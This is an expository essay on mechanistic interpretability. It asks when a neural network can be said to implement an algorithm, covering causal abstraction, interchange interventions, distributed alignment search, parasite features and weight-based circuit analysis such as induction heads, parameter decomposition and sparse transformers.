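In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that almost anything passes this test. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) summarises his conclusion as saying that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite-state automaton (a machine with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them). For example, a traffic light goes from green to amber to red and back to green. A rock warming in the sun passes through four physical states, r₁ to r₄. If we label r₁ and r₄ "green", r₂ "amber" and r₃ "red", the rock has run the traffic-light program. In 1992 John Searle drew the related conclusion that physics alone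 does not determine which symbols a system is manipulating.

David Chalmers replied that a system implements a program only if it has the right causal organisation. It must have separate parts that correspond to the parts of the program's state, and the system's parts must affect one another as the program specifies, including in transitions that did not occur.

Suppose a calculator adds 1, 2 and 3 by storing 3 (the sum of the first two numbers) and then displaying 6. Someone records the electrical signals in its memory and display and plays them back through the same components, which go through the same states again. If the first number had been 5, the calculator would have stored 7 and displayed 10, but the playback would still have produced 3 and 6. The playback matches the calculator only at the token level, on this one run, so it fails Chalmers's type-level requirement.

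According to *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), Putnam's arguments still apply even if the full set of transitions is required, because nothing stops us from defining states arbitrarily. We could define "the memory holds 7" as a long list of unrelated physical conditions, chosen so that the required transitions hold. Chalmers's reply therefore needs some limit on how we may define states. Interpretability researchers ran into the same problem in 2025.

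### Two models and a map between them

Causal abstraction makes the requirement of a shared causal organisation precise enough to test. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, propose it as a common language for mechanistic interpretability. It treats the network as a low-level causal model L and the algorithm as a high-level causal model H, both like the models in Halpern's definition of a cause.

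An alignment connects the algorithm's high-level variables to the network's low-level variables. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) describes an alignment as assigning each high-level variable its own group of low-level variables. The groups do not overlap, and some low-level variables may belong to no group. For each group, a function converts the values of its variables into a value of the high-level variable.

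Geiger, Harding and Icard give an example with a small network they wrote by hand. Two of its neurons compare the inputs x₁ and x₂:

n₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

n₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

The high-level variable "x₁ and x₂ are the same" corresponds to this pair of neurons, and its value is "yes" when n₁ = n₂. If the inputs are 5 and 3, the neurons are 2 and 0, so the variable's value is "no".

Together, the functions for the groups give a map τ from states of the network to states of the algorithm, and a map ω from interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm. H is a causal abstraction of L if

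τ(Run(L after intervention i)) = Run(H after intervention ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. In other words, we can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, or translate the intervention first and run the algorithm, and we get the same answer either way.

### Swapping a partial sum

Suppose we think that a network computes a + b + c in two steps, first S = a + b and then S + c, and that a certain group of neurons stores S. To test this, we can use an interchange intervention, which is activation patching applied to the network and the algorithm together:

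1. Run both the network and the algorithm on a base input, (1, 2, 3), and a source input, (4, 5, 6).
2. In the algorithm, replace the base value of S, which is 3, with the source value, which is 9. The output becomes 9 + 3 = 12.
3. In the network, patch the group's activations from the source run into the base run.
4. Check whether the network also outputs 12.

If the network outputs 6, the later layers do not use these neurons in this run. If it outputs 15, the neurons probably carry the complete sum for the source input.

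An output of 12 is what the hypothesis predicts, but here it is weak evidence. Each number in the source input is 3 higher than the corresponding number in the base input, so a network that started by adding a different pair would give the same result. Another source input separates the possibilities:

| Source input | If the neurons store a + b | If they store b + c | If they store a + c |
|---|---|---|---|
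| (4, 5, 6) | 9 + 3 = 12 | 11 + 1 = 12 | 10 + 2 = 12 |
| (7, 2, 5) | 9 + 3 = 12 | 7 + 1 = 8 | 12 + 2 = 14 |

Researchers therefore test many pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

IIA = (pairs on which the network's answer after the swap matches the algorithm's) / (all pairs tested)

If the network gives the algorithm's answer on 940 of 1,000 pairs, its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 94%. Strict causal abstraction requires a match on every pair.

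### Distributed alignment search

Trained networks seldom keep a variable in neurons of its own. Suppose that two neurons store S and c in a mixed form:

n₁ = 0.8S − 0.6c

n₂ = 0.6S + 0.8c

Neither neuron stores S. On the base input, where S and c are both 3, the neurons have the values 0.6 and 4.2. On the source input (4, 5, 6), where S is 9 and c is 6, they have the values 3.6 and 10.2. If the later layers correctly recover S + c, copying only n₁ from the source run gives an output of 6.6, and copying only n₂ gives 14.4.

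But S is still there, and we can recover it by rotating the two axes, since S = 0.8n₁ + 0.6n₂ and c = −0.6n₁ + 0.8n₂. If we rotate, replace S with 9, leave c at 3, and rotate back, the neurons have the values 5.4 and 7.8, and the network outputs 12.

Distributed alignment search, or DAS, finds such a rotation automatically. The researcher chooses a layer and the number of rotated coordinates that will stand for the variable. DAS then makes many interchange interventions and adjusts the rotation, but not the network, to make the algorithm's answers more probable. In symbols, it minimises

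loss = −Σ log p(y | base input, swap)

where y is the algorithm's answer after the same swap. The researcher then measures IIA on pairs that DAS did not use for training.

Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a network that researchers trained on a task called hierarchical equality, which asks whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. The answer is yes if the objects are the same within both pairs, as with two circles and two squares, or different within both pairs. The researchers could not find groups of neurons that corresponded to the two comparisons within the pairs, but they found both comparisons after rotating the activations of a layer.

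DAS checks the network's final answers and does not directly check how the network computes the variable. A low loss counts as evidence of implementation only if the search could not have produced the right answers in some other way.

### A claim about a stated set

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) defines causal abstraction relative to a dataset of input pairs and requires it to hold for every pair. Implementation is therefore a type-level claim that covers all the pairs in the dataset. If a, b and c can each be any digit from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs of base and source. The claim that the network implements S + c then predicts the results of a million experiments, most of which nobody will run.

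The definition covers only inputs in the dataset. The network might use another method for two-digit numbers or fail on them. Similarly, an IIA of 100% on IOI prompts with the correct name first would not show that GPT-2 small implements the same algorithm for the other name order, for which it seems to use a different circuit.

Interchange interventions are also limited to setting S to values that some input produces, which for single digits means 0 to 18. They do not show what would happen if S were 50. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) calls abstractions tested this way "input-restricted" and says researchers normally use this kind in practice.

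### Any network, any algorithm

A rotation is only one way of redescribing a layer. In principle, any function φ will do if it can be reversed, so that we can translate the activations, change one coordinate and translate back. Sutter and colleagues asked what happens if φ can be as complicated as we like. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then an input-restricted abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

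- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activations that would make the network give it.
- The network is wide and deep enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one spare neuron in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

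Most of these conditions are mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that, assuming unlimited numerical precision, the second condition holds with probability one for transformers with random initial weights. The third can fail in theory for language models with large vocabularies, though previous work suggests that it mostly holds in practice.

The proof works by letting φ do the computing. Suppose that a network adds b and c first, and we want to "show" that it adds a and b first. We can construct φ as follows:

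1. Because every input leaves different activations, φ can translate them into a list of code numbers, each of which identifies the input. The input (1, 2, 3) might become (0.123, 0.123), and (4, 5, 6) might become (0.456, 0.456).
2. Let the first code number stand for S. Anyone who has the code can look up the input and add its first two numbers.
3. An interchange intervention on S produces the list (0.456, 0.123). No input produces this list, so we are still free to choose which activations it should translate back into.
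4. Look up both codes. The first gives S = 9, and the second gives c = 3, so the algorithm's answer is 12. Choose some unused activations that make the network output 12.

If we do this for every possible swap, IIA is 100%. There are always enough unused activations, because there are uncountably many real numbers and only countably many required combinations. But φ looks up S and adds c to it, while the network only turns suitable activations into "12". The same construction would work for an algorithm that adds a and c first.

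Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that this is a stronger form of Putnam's argument. Putnam's mappings had to match only sequences of states, while these mappings also match the outcome of every interchange intervention. Testing counterfactuals therefore doesn't rule out trivial implementations if the mapping can depend on the outcomes it is supposed to predict.

### Perfect scores on untrained networks

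Sutter and colleagues then tested whether a search could find such maps in practice. They compared versions of φ based on single neurons, on rotations (as in ordinary DAS), and on a reversible neural network that could learn non-linear maps.

The hierarchical equality experiments used a small network with three layers. With rotations, IIA for the algorithm that makes both comparisons fell sharply in the third layer, as earlier researchers had found. With non-linear maps, IIA was close to perfect in every layer. The apparent location of the variables therefore depended on the kind of map, and the drop with rotations is not enough to show that the network had finished the comparisons by the third layer. In an untrained network with random weights, the most complex map still reached an IIA of over 80%.

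The indirect object identification (IOI) experiments used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the first or second name is repeated, and it outputs the other name. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. Non-linear maps nevertheless gave an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100% on untrained models of every size.

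The theorem does not cover these models because it assumes that the network solves the task. The algorithm cannot be an abstraction of an untrained model in the strict sense, because when the base and the source are the same prompt, the swap changes nothing, whatever φ is, and the model gives its usual wrong answer. A high IIA on pairs of different prompts can hide this, so researchers should always report the model's ordinary accuracy alongside IIA.

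Simpler maps became sufficient as the model trained. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. A non-linear map with eight layers had nearly perfect IIA from the start of training onward, whereas maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later. The IIA of rotations roughly followed the model's own accuracy and approached 100% only at the end. This suggests that training created something that simpler maps can capture, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot turn that intuition into a formal argument for rotations.

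Some maps were also hard to find. One of the algorithms for hierarchical equality copies the first object and computes the answer in a single step. IIA for this algorithm stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, although the theorem implies that a perfect map should exist. Further experiments suggested that the activations contain the necessary information but that the reversible network was not powerful enough to use it.

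### Is a trivial implementation still an implementation?

Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction is uninformative without assumptions about how networks encode information. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem but are inclined to count a network as implementing an algorithm even if the map between the two is completely unrestricted. They reason that such a map still offers control in principle, because it shows how to change the network's state so that its output changes as the algorithm predicts. However, they think it often fails to provide a good explanation.

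A circuit for hierarchical equality with two internal variables illustrates the problem. D₁ records whether the first pair of objects is the same. D₂ contains the final answer, computed from all four objects at once, and the output copies it. No part of the circuit records whether the second pair is the same, but anyone can infer this from D₁ and D₂. For example, if the first pair is the same and the final answer is "yes", the second pair must be the same.

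With this inference built into the map, the circuit implements the algorithm that compares each pair separately and then compares the results. But intervening on one variable of the algorithm may require rewiring the circuit. For example, to set "the first pair is the same" to a chosen value, we have to replace the rule for D₂ with one that depends only on the second pair. Many people would deny that this circuit really uses the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard trace that intuition to what we expect of a good explanation.

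They give three reasons for wanting more than control over a fixed set of behaviours. We observe only a small sample of what a system does, we may want to predict how further training will change it, and tasks are usually open-ended. Suppose a child can do hierarchical equality with shapes and faces. If she does it by comparing the two items in each pair and then comparing the results, she should also manage with arrows that point up or down, once she can tell the arrows apart. A map built case by case for shapes and faces gives no reason to expect this.

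They therefore want explanatory maps to use states that are "native to how the system works", so that new inputs lead to the right values of the algorithm's variables. The maps that meet this standard may differ between brains and artificial networks, and between tasks. They also consider requiring the states to be "natural" in some deeper sense, or to represent something for independent reasons, but note that either requirement would go beyond explaining a system in terms of how it can be manipulated and controlled.

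The disagreement is partly about the word "implement", since both groups agree that we learn little about how a network works from an unrestricted map. The appeal to control is also weaker than it seems for the maps in the proof, because such a map must already compute the answer 12 to find the activations that make the network output it. For a claim about causal organisation, how the map is restricted matters more than whether we use the word "implement", because saying that a network implements an algorithm "under some map" adds almost nothing to saying that it solves the task.

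### Restricting the map to linear functions

The most common restriction is that the map must be linear. This rules out the code numbers in Sutter and colleagues' proof, because a linear map cannot assign activations to each swap separately. There is also some independent reason to require linearity, since later parts of a network can easily read information that is stored linearly.

Allowing only linear maps may also rule out real mechanisms. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks store a symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the sequence in the vector's magnitude, and no linear map separates the two. If we allowed only linear maps, we would wrongly conclude that these networks do not track position. Geiger, Harding and Icard add that nobody has yet shown a causal variable with a non-linear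 representation in a pretrained large language model. This is somewhat reassuring, but a field that mostly searches with linear maps would be slow to find one.

Linear maps can also produce false positives. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear map can combine two unrelated directions in a network into a variable the network never uses. One direction separates inputs into two groups, and the other changes the output.

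In their thought experiment, a language model chooses "is" for singular subjects and "are" for plural ones. Someone adds a neuron, g, that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything. Suppose g is −1 for "the man" and +1 for "the woman". Another direction, n, controls the verb, which is plural if n is above 0. Both subjects are singular, so n is −1 for both.

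We now describe the state with two new coordinates:

u = g

v = n − g

We translate back with g = u and n = u + v. For "the man", u is −1 and v is 0. If we replace u with +1, its value for "the woman", g and n both become +1, and the model switches from "is" to "are". The model appears to use gender to choose between a singular and a plural verb only because of the coordinates we chose. The paper calls a variable like u a parasite feature.

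With these numbers, a pure rotation could raise n only to 0, because a rotation cannot stretch distances. If the two genders were further apart, a rotation would also work. *Parasite Features* proves that invertible linear maps can create such variables under fairly general conditions, and that rotations can do so under stricter ones. The two groups of activations must be far enough apart, and each compact enough, for the map to push one group across the output boundary without scattering the other.

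### A carry that the model may not use

The researchers found the gender-and-number variable in a real model, Pythia 1B, without adding a neuron. Their map was only slightly more flexible than ordinary DAS: a rotation followed by a linear function of two coordinates. The swaps strongly affected the verb. Rotations alone had some effect but did not work consistently.

Nobody would propose that a model uses gender to choose between "is" and "are", so this false positive is harmless. A second case is more worrying because it involves a variable that an established benchmark treats as one language models might plausibly use. The variable is the 1 that people carry when they add two-digit numbers whose last digits sum to 10 or more. There is a carry in "27 + 64" but not in "18 + 11", so if a model uses the carry, replacing its value in the first sum with its value from the second should change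 the answer from 91 to 81.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the slightly more flexible map produced such swaps successfully. But when the researchers varied the activations along the two coordinates and recorded the outputs, the direction separating sums with a carry from sums without one was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer by 10. The activations from undisturbed prompts also lay outside the region that produced those prompts' own output, whereas they lay inside it for subject-verb number agreement, a feature the researchers had good reason to think was real.

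The researchers then removed both coordinates from the model, and its accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random pairs of coordinates instead gave an average accuracy of 99.12%. The researchers could also use the direction that detected a carry to change answers by amounts other than 10, which would make no sense in ordinary addition.

This is good evidence that the map supplied the connection, but it does not prove that the model has no carry variable. The real variable could be elsewhere, or the model could compensate for the loss of the coordinates, as backup heads do for name movers. The researchers note that the small drop in accuracy is not conclusive.

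### Choosing the simplest map

Another proposal is to prefer simple maps. This counts against the code-number construction, which needs a separate entry for every swap. But it does not exclude the parasite features in Pythia and Llama, which came from simple maps.

Any limit on the map's complexity also needs a justification. Sutter and colleagues compare the problem to an older debate about probes, small models trained to read information from a network's activations. A powerful probe may learn the task instead of revealing what the network has learned, while a weak one may miss information that the network uses. Researchers tried measuring the trade-off between a probe's accuracy and its complexity, but never agreed on the right balance. If a network encodes information in a complicated way, even the simplest map that reads it correctly will be complicated.

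Comparing a model before and after training is more informative than setting a fixed limit on the map's complexity. In the largest Pythia model, a map with one or two layers could reach perfect IIA only after the model was trained. A map with eight layers could also do so before training, so its success was not evidence of what the model had learned.

*Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) places the restriction on the network instead of the map. It assumes that the connections between low-level variables have a low-rank structure, which roughly means that many variables act through a few common factors. A search can then recover those factors without fitting a map to an algorithm chosen in advance, and under further assumptions the result is unique apart from trivial differences. Whether large language models have this structure is a separate empirical question, and the paper's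 test on a network trained for an arithmetic task was only qualitative.

### Can a search find the map?

The theorem proves that a map exists but not that anyone can find it from a limited number of examples. Requiring the map to be learnable would exclude some trivial implementations. For hierarchical equality, none of the searches found a working map for the algorithm that copies the first object.

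But the searches did find perfect maps for IOI in untrained models. This requirement could also exclude real mechanisms, because a search may fail just because its method is weak. And if implementation depended on what a search can find, a better search method could make an unchanged network implement a new algorithm.

### Testing the map on new inputs

Geiger, Harding and Icard connect generalisation more closely with explanation than any other restriction. Whether a map passes a test of generalisation depends on which inputs are new. Sutter and colleagues' maps for untrained models worked on prompts that the search had not used. However, when they trained a map for IOI on one set of names and tested it on another, IIA was low. A map that had found a variable for "which name occurs twice" should work whichever names the prompts contain, so testing with new names reveals a failure that can't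 be seen in the ordinary test.

If the swaps stop working on new inputs, the likely explanation depends on whether the model still answers those inputs correctly. If it does, the map may have memorised its training examples, or the model may have switched to another mechanism. If it does not, the model's mechanism may simply have a narrow range. Requiring a map to work on every wording would exclude mechanisms that exist only for one family of prompts. The new inputs should therefore come from the range that the claim covers and differ from the training examples in ways that are irrelevant to the algorithm.

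Generalisation can also provide positive evidence. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite work by Huang and colleagues, who located variables with linear maps and used them to predict how a model would behave on variants of a task. In one task, the model judged whether a price lay between two numbers, and a variant changed the currency from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira. The model tended to answer correctly when it had matched the new input to the algorithm it already used.

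A parasite feature could pass even this test. In the "the man" and "the woman" example, the swap would work for any subject whose gender the model records in the same direction, including subjects not used in the search. To rule out a parasite feature, we need to know whether the variable affects the output when nobody intervenes. The carry experiments tested this by checking where undisturbed prompts lie and by removing the coordinates. A real mechanism could fail the removal test if it has a backup, so we would have to disable the backup too, as Gong and colleagues did for the name movers.

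## Can a model's causal organisation be read from its weights?

A model's weights are the same on every prompt, unlike the activations that most circuit claims are based on. Together with the architecture, the weights determine the model's output for every input and the result of every possible patch or ablation. Any true claim about the model's causal organisation is true because of its weights, so it seems natural to study them directly.

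The difficulty is that the weights determine all the dependencies at once and do not show how to divide the model into parts. Suppose a layer computes two outputs from two inputs:

y₁ = 2x₁ + x₂

y₂ = x₁ + 2x₂

We can describe this as four connections, one from each input to each output. We can also describe it as two parts, one that responds to the sum of the inputs and one that responds to their difference:

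y₁ = 1.5(x₁ + x₂) + 0.5(x₁ − x₂)

y₂ = 1.5(x₁ + x₂) − 0.5(x₁ − x₂)

Both descriptions are correct, and the four numbers give no reason to prefer either. The problem is worse in a transformer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that one could rotate the coordinates of the residual stream, adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and get a model with different weights and exactly the same behaviour.

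### Two tables for each attention head

Some products of weight matrices do have a clear meaning. Elhage and colleagues studied small transformers with one or two layers of attention heads and no MLP blocks. They combined each head's query and key matrices into one matrix, and its value and output matrices into another:

W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

W_OV = W_O W_V

The query-key matrix determines where the head attends, and the output-value matrix determines what it writes when it attends there. In a one-layer model, the heads read the text tokens' embeddings directly (ignoring position). If e(a) is the embedding of text token a and W_U is the matrix that converts the stream into logits, then

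e(b)ᵀ W_QK e(a) = the score for attending from b back to a

W_U W_OV e(a) = the change in every logit if the head attends fully to a.

This gives two tables per head, each covering every pair of text tokens, including pairs that no prompt has ever contained. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries.

The tables can reveal errors that would otherwise be hard to explain. Suppose a head attends from "in" and "at" back to "keep", and raises the logits of "mind" and "bay" so that the model can complete "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The head's output depends only on "keep", so it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors.

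Elhage and colleagues also looked for a simple test of whether a head copies. An eigenvector of the output-value table is a combination of text tokens that the table maps to a multiple of itself, and the multiple is the eigenvalue. If the eigenvalue is positive, attending to that combination raises the logits of the same text tokens. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were mainly copying. But the test can give the wrong answer, as they acknowledge. Suppose that attending to A changes the logits of A and B by −1 and −3, and attending to B changes them by +2 and +4. Both eigenvalues are positive (1 and 2), yet attending to A lowers A's logit.

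The tables also leave out part of the context. A head divides its attention among all the earlier positions, so a high score for "keep" may have little effect if another word scores higher.

### Reading an induction head

An induction head continues a repeated sequence. If a text contains "Mary Smith" and later "Mary" again, the head helps the model predict "Smith". This takes two heads in different layers:

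1. At "Smith", an earlier head attends to the preceding text token and writes information about "Mary" to the stream.
2. At the second "Mary", the induction head looks for a position that carries this information, and so attends to "Smith".
3. The induction head copies "Smith" to the output.

The link between the heads is visible in the weights. If W_OV′ is the output-value matrix of the earlier head, the induction head's score for a position includes the term

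e(b)ᵀ W_QK W_OV′ e(a)

where b is the current text token and a is the one just before that position. If the values are highest when a and b are the same, the induction head attends to whatever followed the last occurrence of the current text token. If its own output-value table also shows copying, the two heads together continue repeated sequences. This is a type-level claim that applies to names the researcher never tried. It also explains why Elhage and colleagues found that induction heads develop only in models with at least two attention layers.

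The calculation works because every step from the embedding to the score is linear once we know where the earlier head attends. MLP blocks are not linear, and Elhage and colleagues left them out partly because they had much less success understanding them.

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known analysis of a network that does contain an MLP block. The network added numbers modulo 113. Its embedding weights represented the numbers mainly as waves of a few frequencies, which amounts to placing them on a few circles. The activations contained the products needed to add angles, and removing the important frequencies ruined performance. The weights, activations and ablations were therefore all evidence for the algorithm that Zhong and colleagues later named the clock. It helped that the researchers could check all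 12,769 possible inputs. But the result describes only the network they studied, since some other networks trained on modular addition use the pizza algorithm.

### Splitting the weights into simple parts

Parameter decomposition tries to find the parts automatically. Two methods from 2025, attribution-based and stochastic parameter decomposition, introduced the approach, mostly on toy models. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended it to a small language model with a method called VPD (adversarial parameter decomposition). It works as follows:

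1. It writes each weight matrix W as a sum of simple matrices and a small remainder Δ:

   W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + Δ

   Each term, or subcomponent, reads one direction in its input (V) and writes one direction in its output (U).

2. A second network estimates how much the model needs each subcomponent at each position in a text. This "causal importance", g, runs from 0 (not needed) to 1 (needed in full).

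3. VPD multiplies each subcomponent by a number between its g and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 stays as it is, while one with g = 0 may be removed, kept or reduced.

4. It trains the subcomponents and the importance estimates so that the model's output stays nearly the same whatever numbers it chooses, with penalties that keep most values of g low.

The stochastic method chooses the numbers in step 3 at random. VPD also searches for the choices that do the most damage.

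A much easier test would require only that the output survive when all the unneeded subcomponents are removed together. A useless decomposition could pass that test by having a separate component for every training text, each marked as unneeded on all the others. This would be a lookup table, much like the code numbers in Sutter and colleagues' proof. VPD excludes it because switching the components for other texts back on would ruin the output.

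The requirement also deals with parts that cancel each other out. If removing both has no effect but removing only one does, VPD has to count both as needed. The requirement is less helpful with redundancy. If either of two parts is enough and adding the other changes nothing, VPD can mark either one as needed and the other as unneeded.

### From a fixed inventory to a single run

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They divided 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 had any measurable role. These 10,000 are a fixed inventory. At each position in a text, which is one step of a run, the model needed an average of 205 of them, or about 2%.

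The size of the inventory does not seem to depend on how many subcomponents the researchers allow. When they varied the maximum from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly different count). By contrast, transcoders given more features used nearly all of them.

However, the needed subcomponents do not reproduce the model's full performance. Using only those with g above 0 at each position raised the prediction error from 2.71 to 2.94, the same error the model had after about 12% of its training.

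Attention scores show most clearly how the inventory relates to a run. The score between two positions is a sum of terms, one for each pair of a query subcomponent and a key subcomponent:

term = (V_q · x_d) × (U_qᵀ R U_k) × (V_k · x_s)

The middle factor is the same in every run for a given distance between the positions, which the rotation R encodes. The outer factors measure how strongly the text activates each subcomponent.

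One query subcomponent, for example, responds to "is" and similar verbs. It interacts strongly with two key subcomponents, one for "it" and one mainly for "there". Suppose the middle factor is 1.5, "is" activates the query at 2.0 and "it" activates the key at 3.0. The term is their product, 9.0. In a sentence that begins "She is", with no "it" or "there" before the verb, the key's activation is about 0, and so is the term. Bushnaq and colleagues found that the query subcomponent responded to most such verbs but usually mattered to the output only after words like "it", "there" or "here". They also found it sometimes linked a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

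Most of the subcomponents examined were spread over several heads. One pair of query and key subcomponents made several heads in the same layer attend to recent text, and removing the query subcomponent greatly weakened this attention. A circuit diagram with heads as its nodes could therefore show one mechanism as several.

None of this comes from weights alone. VPD learns the subcomponents from the model's behaviour on text, and even the "static" measure of interaction uses average activations to determine whether a pair raises or lowers attention. The global weights of transcoders have a similar limitation.

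### Six subcomponents or 150?

Bushnaq and colleagues also traced which subcomponents the model uses to predict "her" in "The princess lost her crown". Six were enough when they only had to work alone, and they gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model's 0.586. But when the other subcomponents were set to whatever hurt this prediction most, the probability fell below 0.0005, because the six omit most of what suppresses other answers. A search that took such settings into account kept 150 subcomponents, and the probability under the same kind of test was 0.443.

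For "The prince lost his crown", the stricter search kept 160 subcomponents, of which 95 were also in the "princess" circuit at the same positions. The shared subcomponents include a path from "lost" that promotes pronouns. The path carrying the information that a princess is female appears only in the "princess" circuit. Because both prompt-level circuits consist of subcomponents from the same inventory, researchers can identify exactly which ones the circuits share.

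In principle, researchers could also combine circuits from different prompts. If one set of subcomponents explains the first prompt and another explains the second, the two sets together should work on both. Adding more prompts could extend token-level claims into a type-level account of the model. This works only if the "unneeded" subcomponents are harmless, and at present many are not. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for damaging settings and 40.2 after 320 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues think complete robustness would be too strict a requirement, because a search can exploit tiny interactions that hardly ever matter, but they do not know how much robustness is enough.

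They also edited the model by hand. One subcomponent was active almost only at the start of emoticons, and changing its output made the model complete them as surprised faces (":o"). Conventional fine-tuning with 947 examples had a better balance of intended and unintended effects than this edit, and the researchers say they chose an easy case. The edit is still useful evidence for a type-level claim, because it changed the weights and they measured its side effects on text throughout the dataset.

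### Training a model to have few weights

Another approach is to train a model whose weights are easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

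They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. A node was a single neuron or channel, and an edge was a single nonzero weight. When the two models performed equally well overall, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary dense model. Replacing the activations outside a circuit with their averages preserved performance on the task, and ablating only the circuit severely reduced it.

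The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another records whether it is single or double. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and the second to copy its type. The main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, including the 9 in the circuit, so Gao and colleagues think it might be possible to find this circuit without any task data. They are less hopeful about their other two examples, which have many more connections.

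One of these determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. The model detects opening brackets and averages the result over the whole text to estimate how deeply the list is nested. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average, and that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would raise it. Both changes caused the model to make errors. This is strong evidence for a type-level claim, because the researchers used the circuit to predict errors on inputs outside the original task, and the long lists caused errors in the complete model as well as in the isolated circuit.

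*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be interpreted individually, which is not true of dense models. It also notes that a weight can contribute differently to many circuits, so an interpretation based on one task may be incomplete.

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and they had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. Sparse weights also do not guarantee one circuit per task, since Wu and colleagues found different circuits for different templates in sparse models.

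### What sparse models can show about ordinary ones

Gao and colleagues hope that sparse and dense models share circuit patterns. The long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, which fits this idea. But two models can make the same mistake for different reasons, and any model that averages over its input could make errors on long lists.

They also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. They changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark from double to single and translated this change into the dense model, which then became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar experiment with colons in Python code had a weaker effect.

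These results show that the dense model contains directions with the expected effects, but not that it computes the values in the same way as the sparse model. The two models were trained to work when activations passed from one to the other, so some agreement was to be expected. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary. For now, a circuit in a sparse model is best treated as a hypothesis about a dense model, which patching or ablation there could test.

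### A capacity and its exercise

*Circuit Fingerprints* (Saurez, Sengar and Har, 2026) makes the stronger claim that circuits in general are "stable structures encoded in the model's weights", and that models do not build new ones for each input. The paper cites earlier work for this claim, including Wang and colleagues' study of IOI, and uses it as the starting point for its own method.

In their experiments, Saurez and colleagues run the model on each of two possible answers alone, such as "Paris" and "Rome", and find the direction that separates the resulting activations. They then score each component by how far its output moves along this direction when the prompt changes from one about France to one about Italy. On three tasks, the circuits found this way were nearly as good as those from EAP. This suggests that the activations for an answer help to locate components that promote it.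 It does not show that the same components promote the answer across wordings, and they did not compare circuits from one prompt to another.

The claim about stability is easier to assess if we distinguish having a capacity from using it. A calculator is built so that it can divide, even while it is adding. Each division is an event that uses this lasting capacity. A model's weights similarly give it lasting capacities that a particular run may or may not use. For example, the query subcomponent for "is" can always combine with the key subcomponent for "it", but does so only when the text contains both words.

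Every circuit is stable in the sense that it is encoded in the weights. This is true even of a circuit that appears on only one prompt in a million, because the model would use it again on that prompt. But different prompts for the same task may exercise different capacities. The weights of GPT-2 small, for instance, contain both of head 9.9's ways of finding the right name, and the order of the names determines which one it uses.

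A model may never use some of its capacities in normal operation. Chen and colleagues' three-edge chain can solve most IOI prompts when nearly everything else is switched off, but the intact model may not use the chain to solve any of them. The backup name movers are a less extreme case, because they do a little copying even in the intact model.

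## What evidence does each kind of circuit claim need?

Showing that a model used a capacity on one prompt takes different evidence from showing that it relies on that capacity in general. The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into a hierarchy that helps match claims with evidence. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply it to interpretability research in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*.

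### Pearl's hierarchy

If h is an internal activation and y is the model's output, the three levels are:

1. Association: do h and y go together? This is written p(y | h), and recording activations is enough to answer it.
2. Intervention: does changing h change y? This is written p(y | do(h = h′)), where "do" means that an experimenter sets the value. Patching and ablation answer questions of this kind.
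3. Counterfactual: on this particular run, would y have been different if h had been h′?

Evidence at one level does not establish a claim at the next. For example, if a classifier can predict from a layer's activations whether a sentence is positive or negative, the layer contains that information, but the model may not use it.

Joshi and colleagues put most patching results at the second level, because these results show how an intervention changes the output on average over a set of prompts. The average doesn't show what happened on each prompt. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 prompts correctly, and 60 after a researcher ablates a head. The ablation may have made 20 correct answers wrong, or it may have made 30 correct answers wrong and corrected 10 others. Comparing the runs with and without the ablation on each prompt would show which answers changed.

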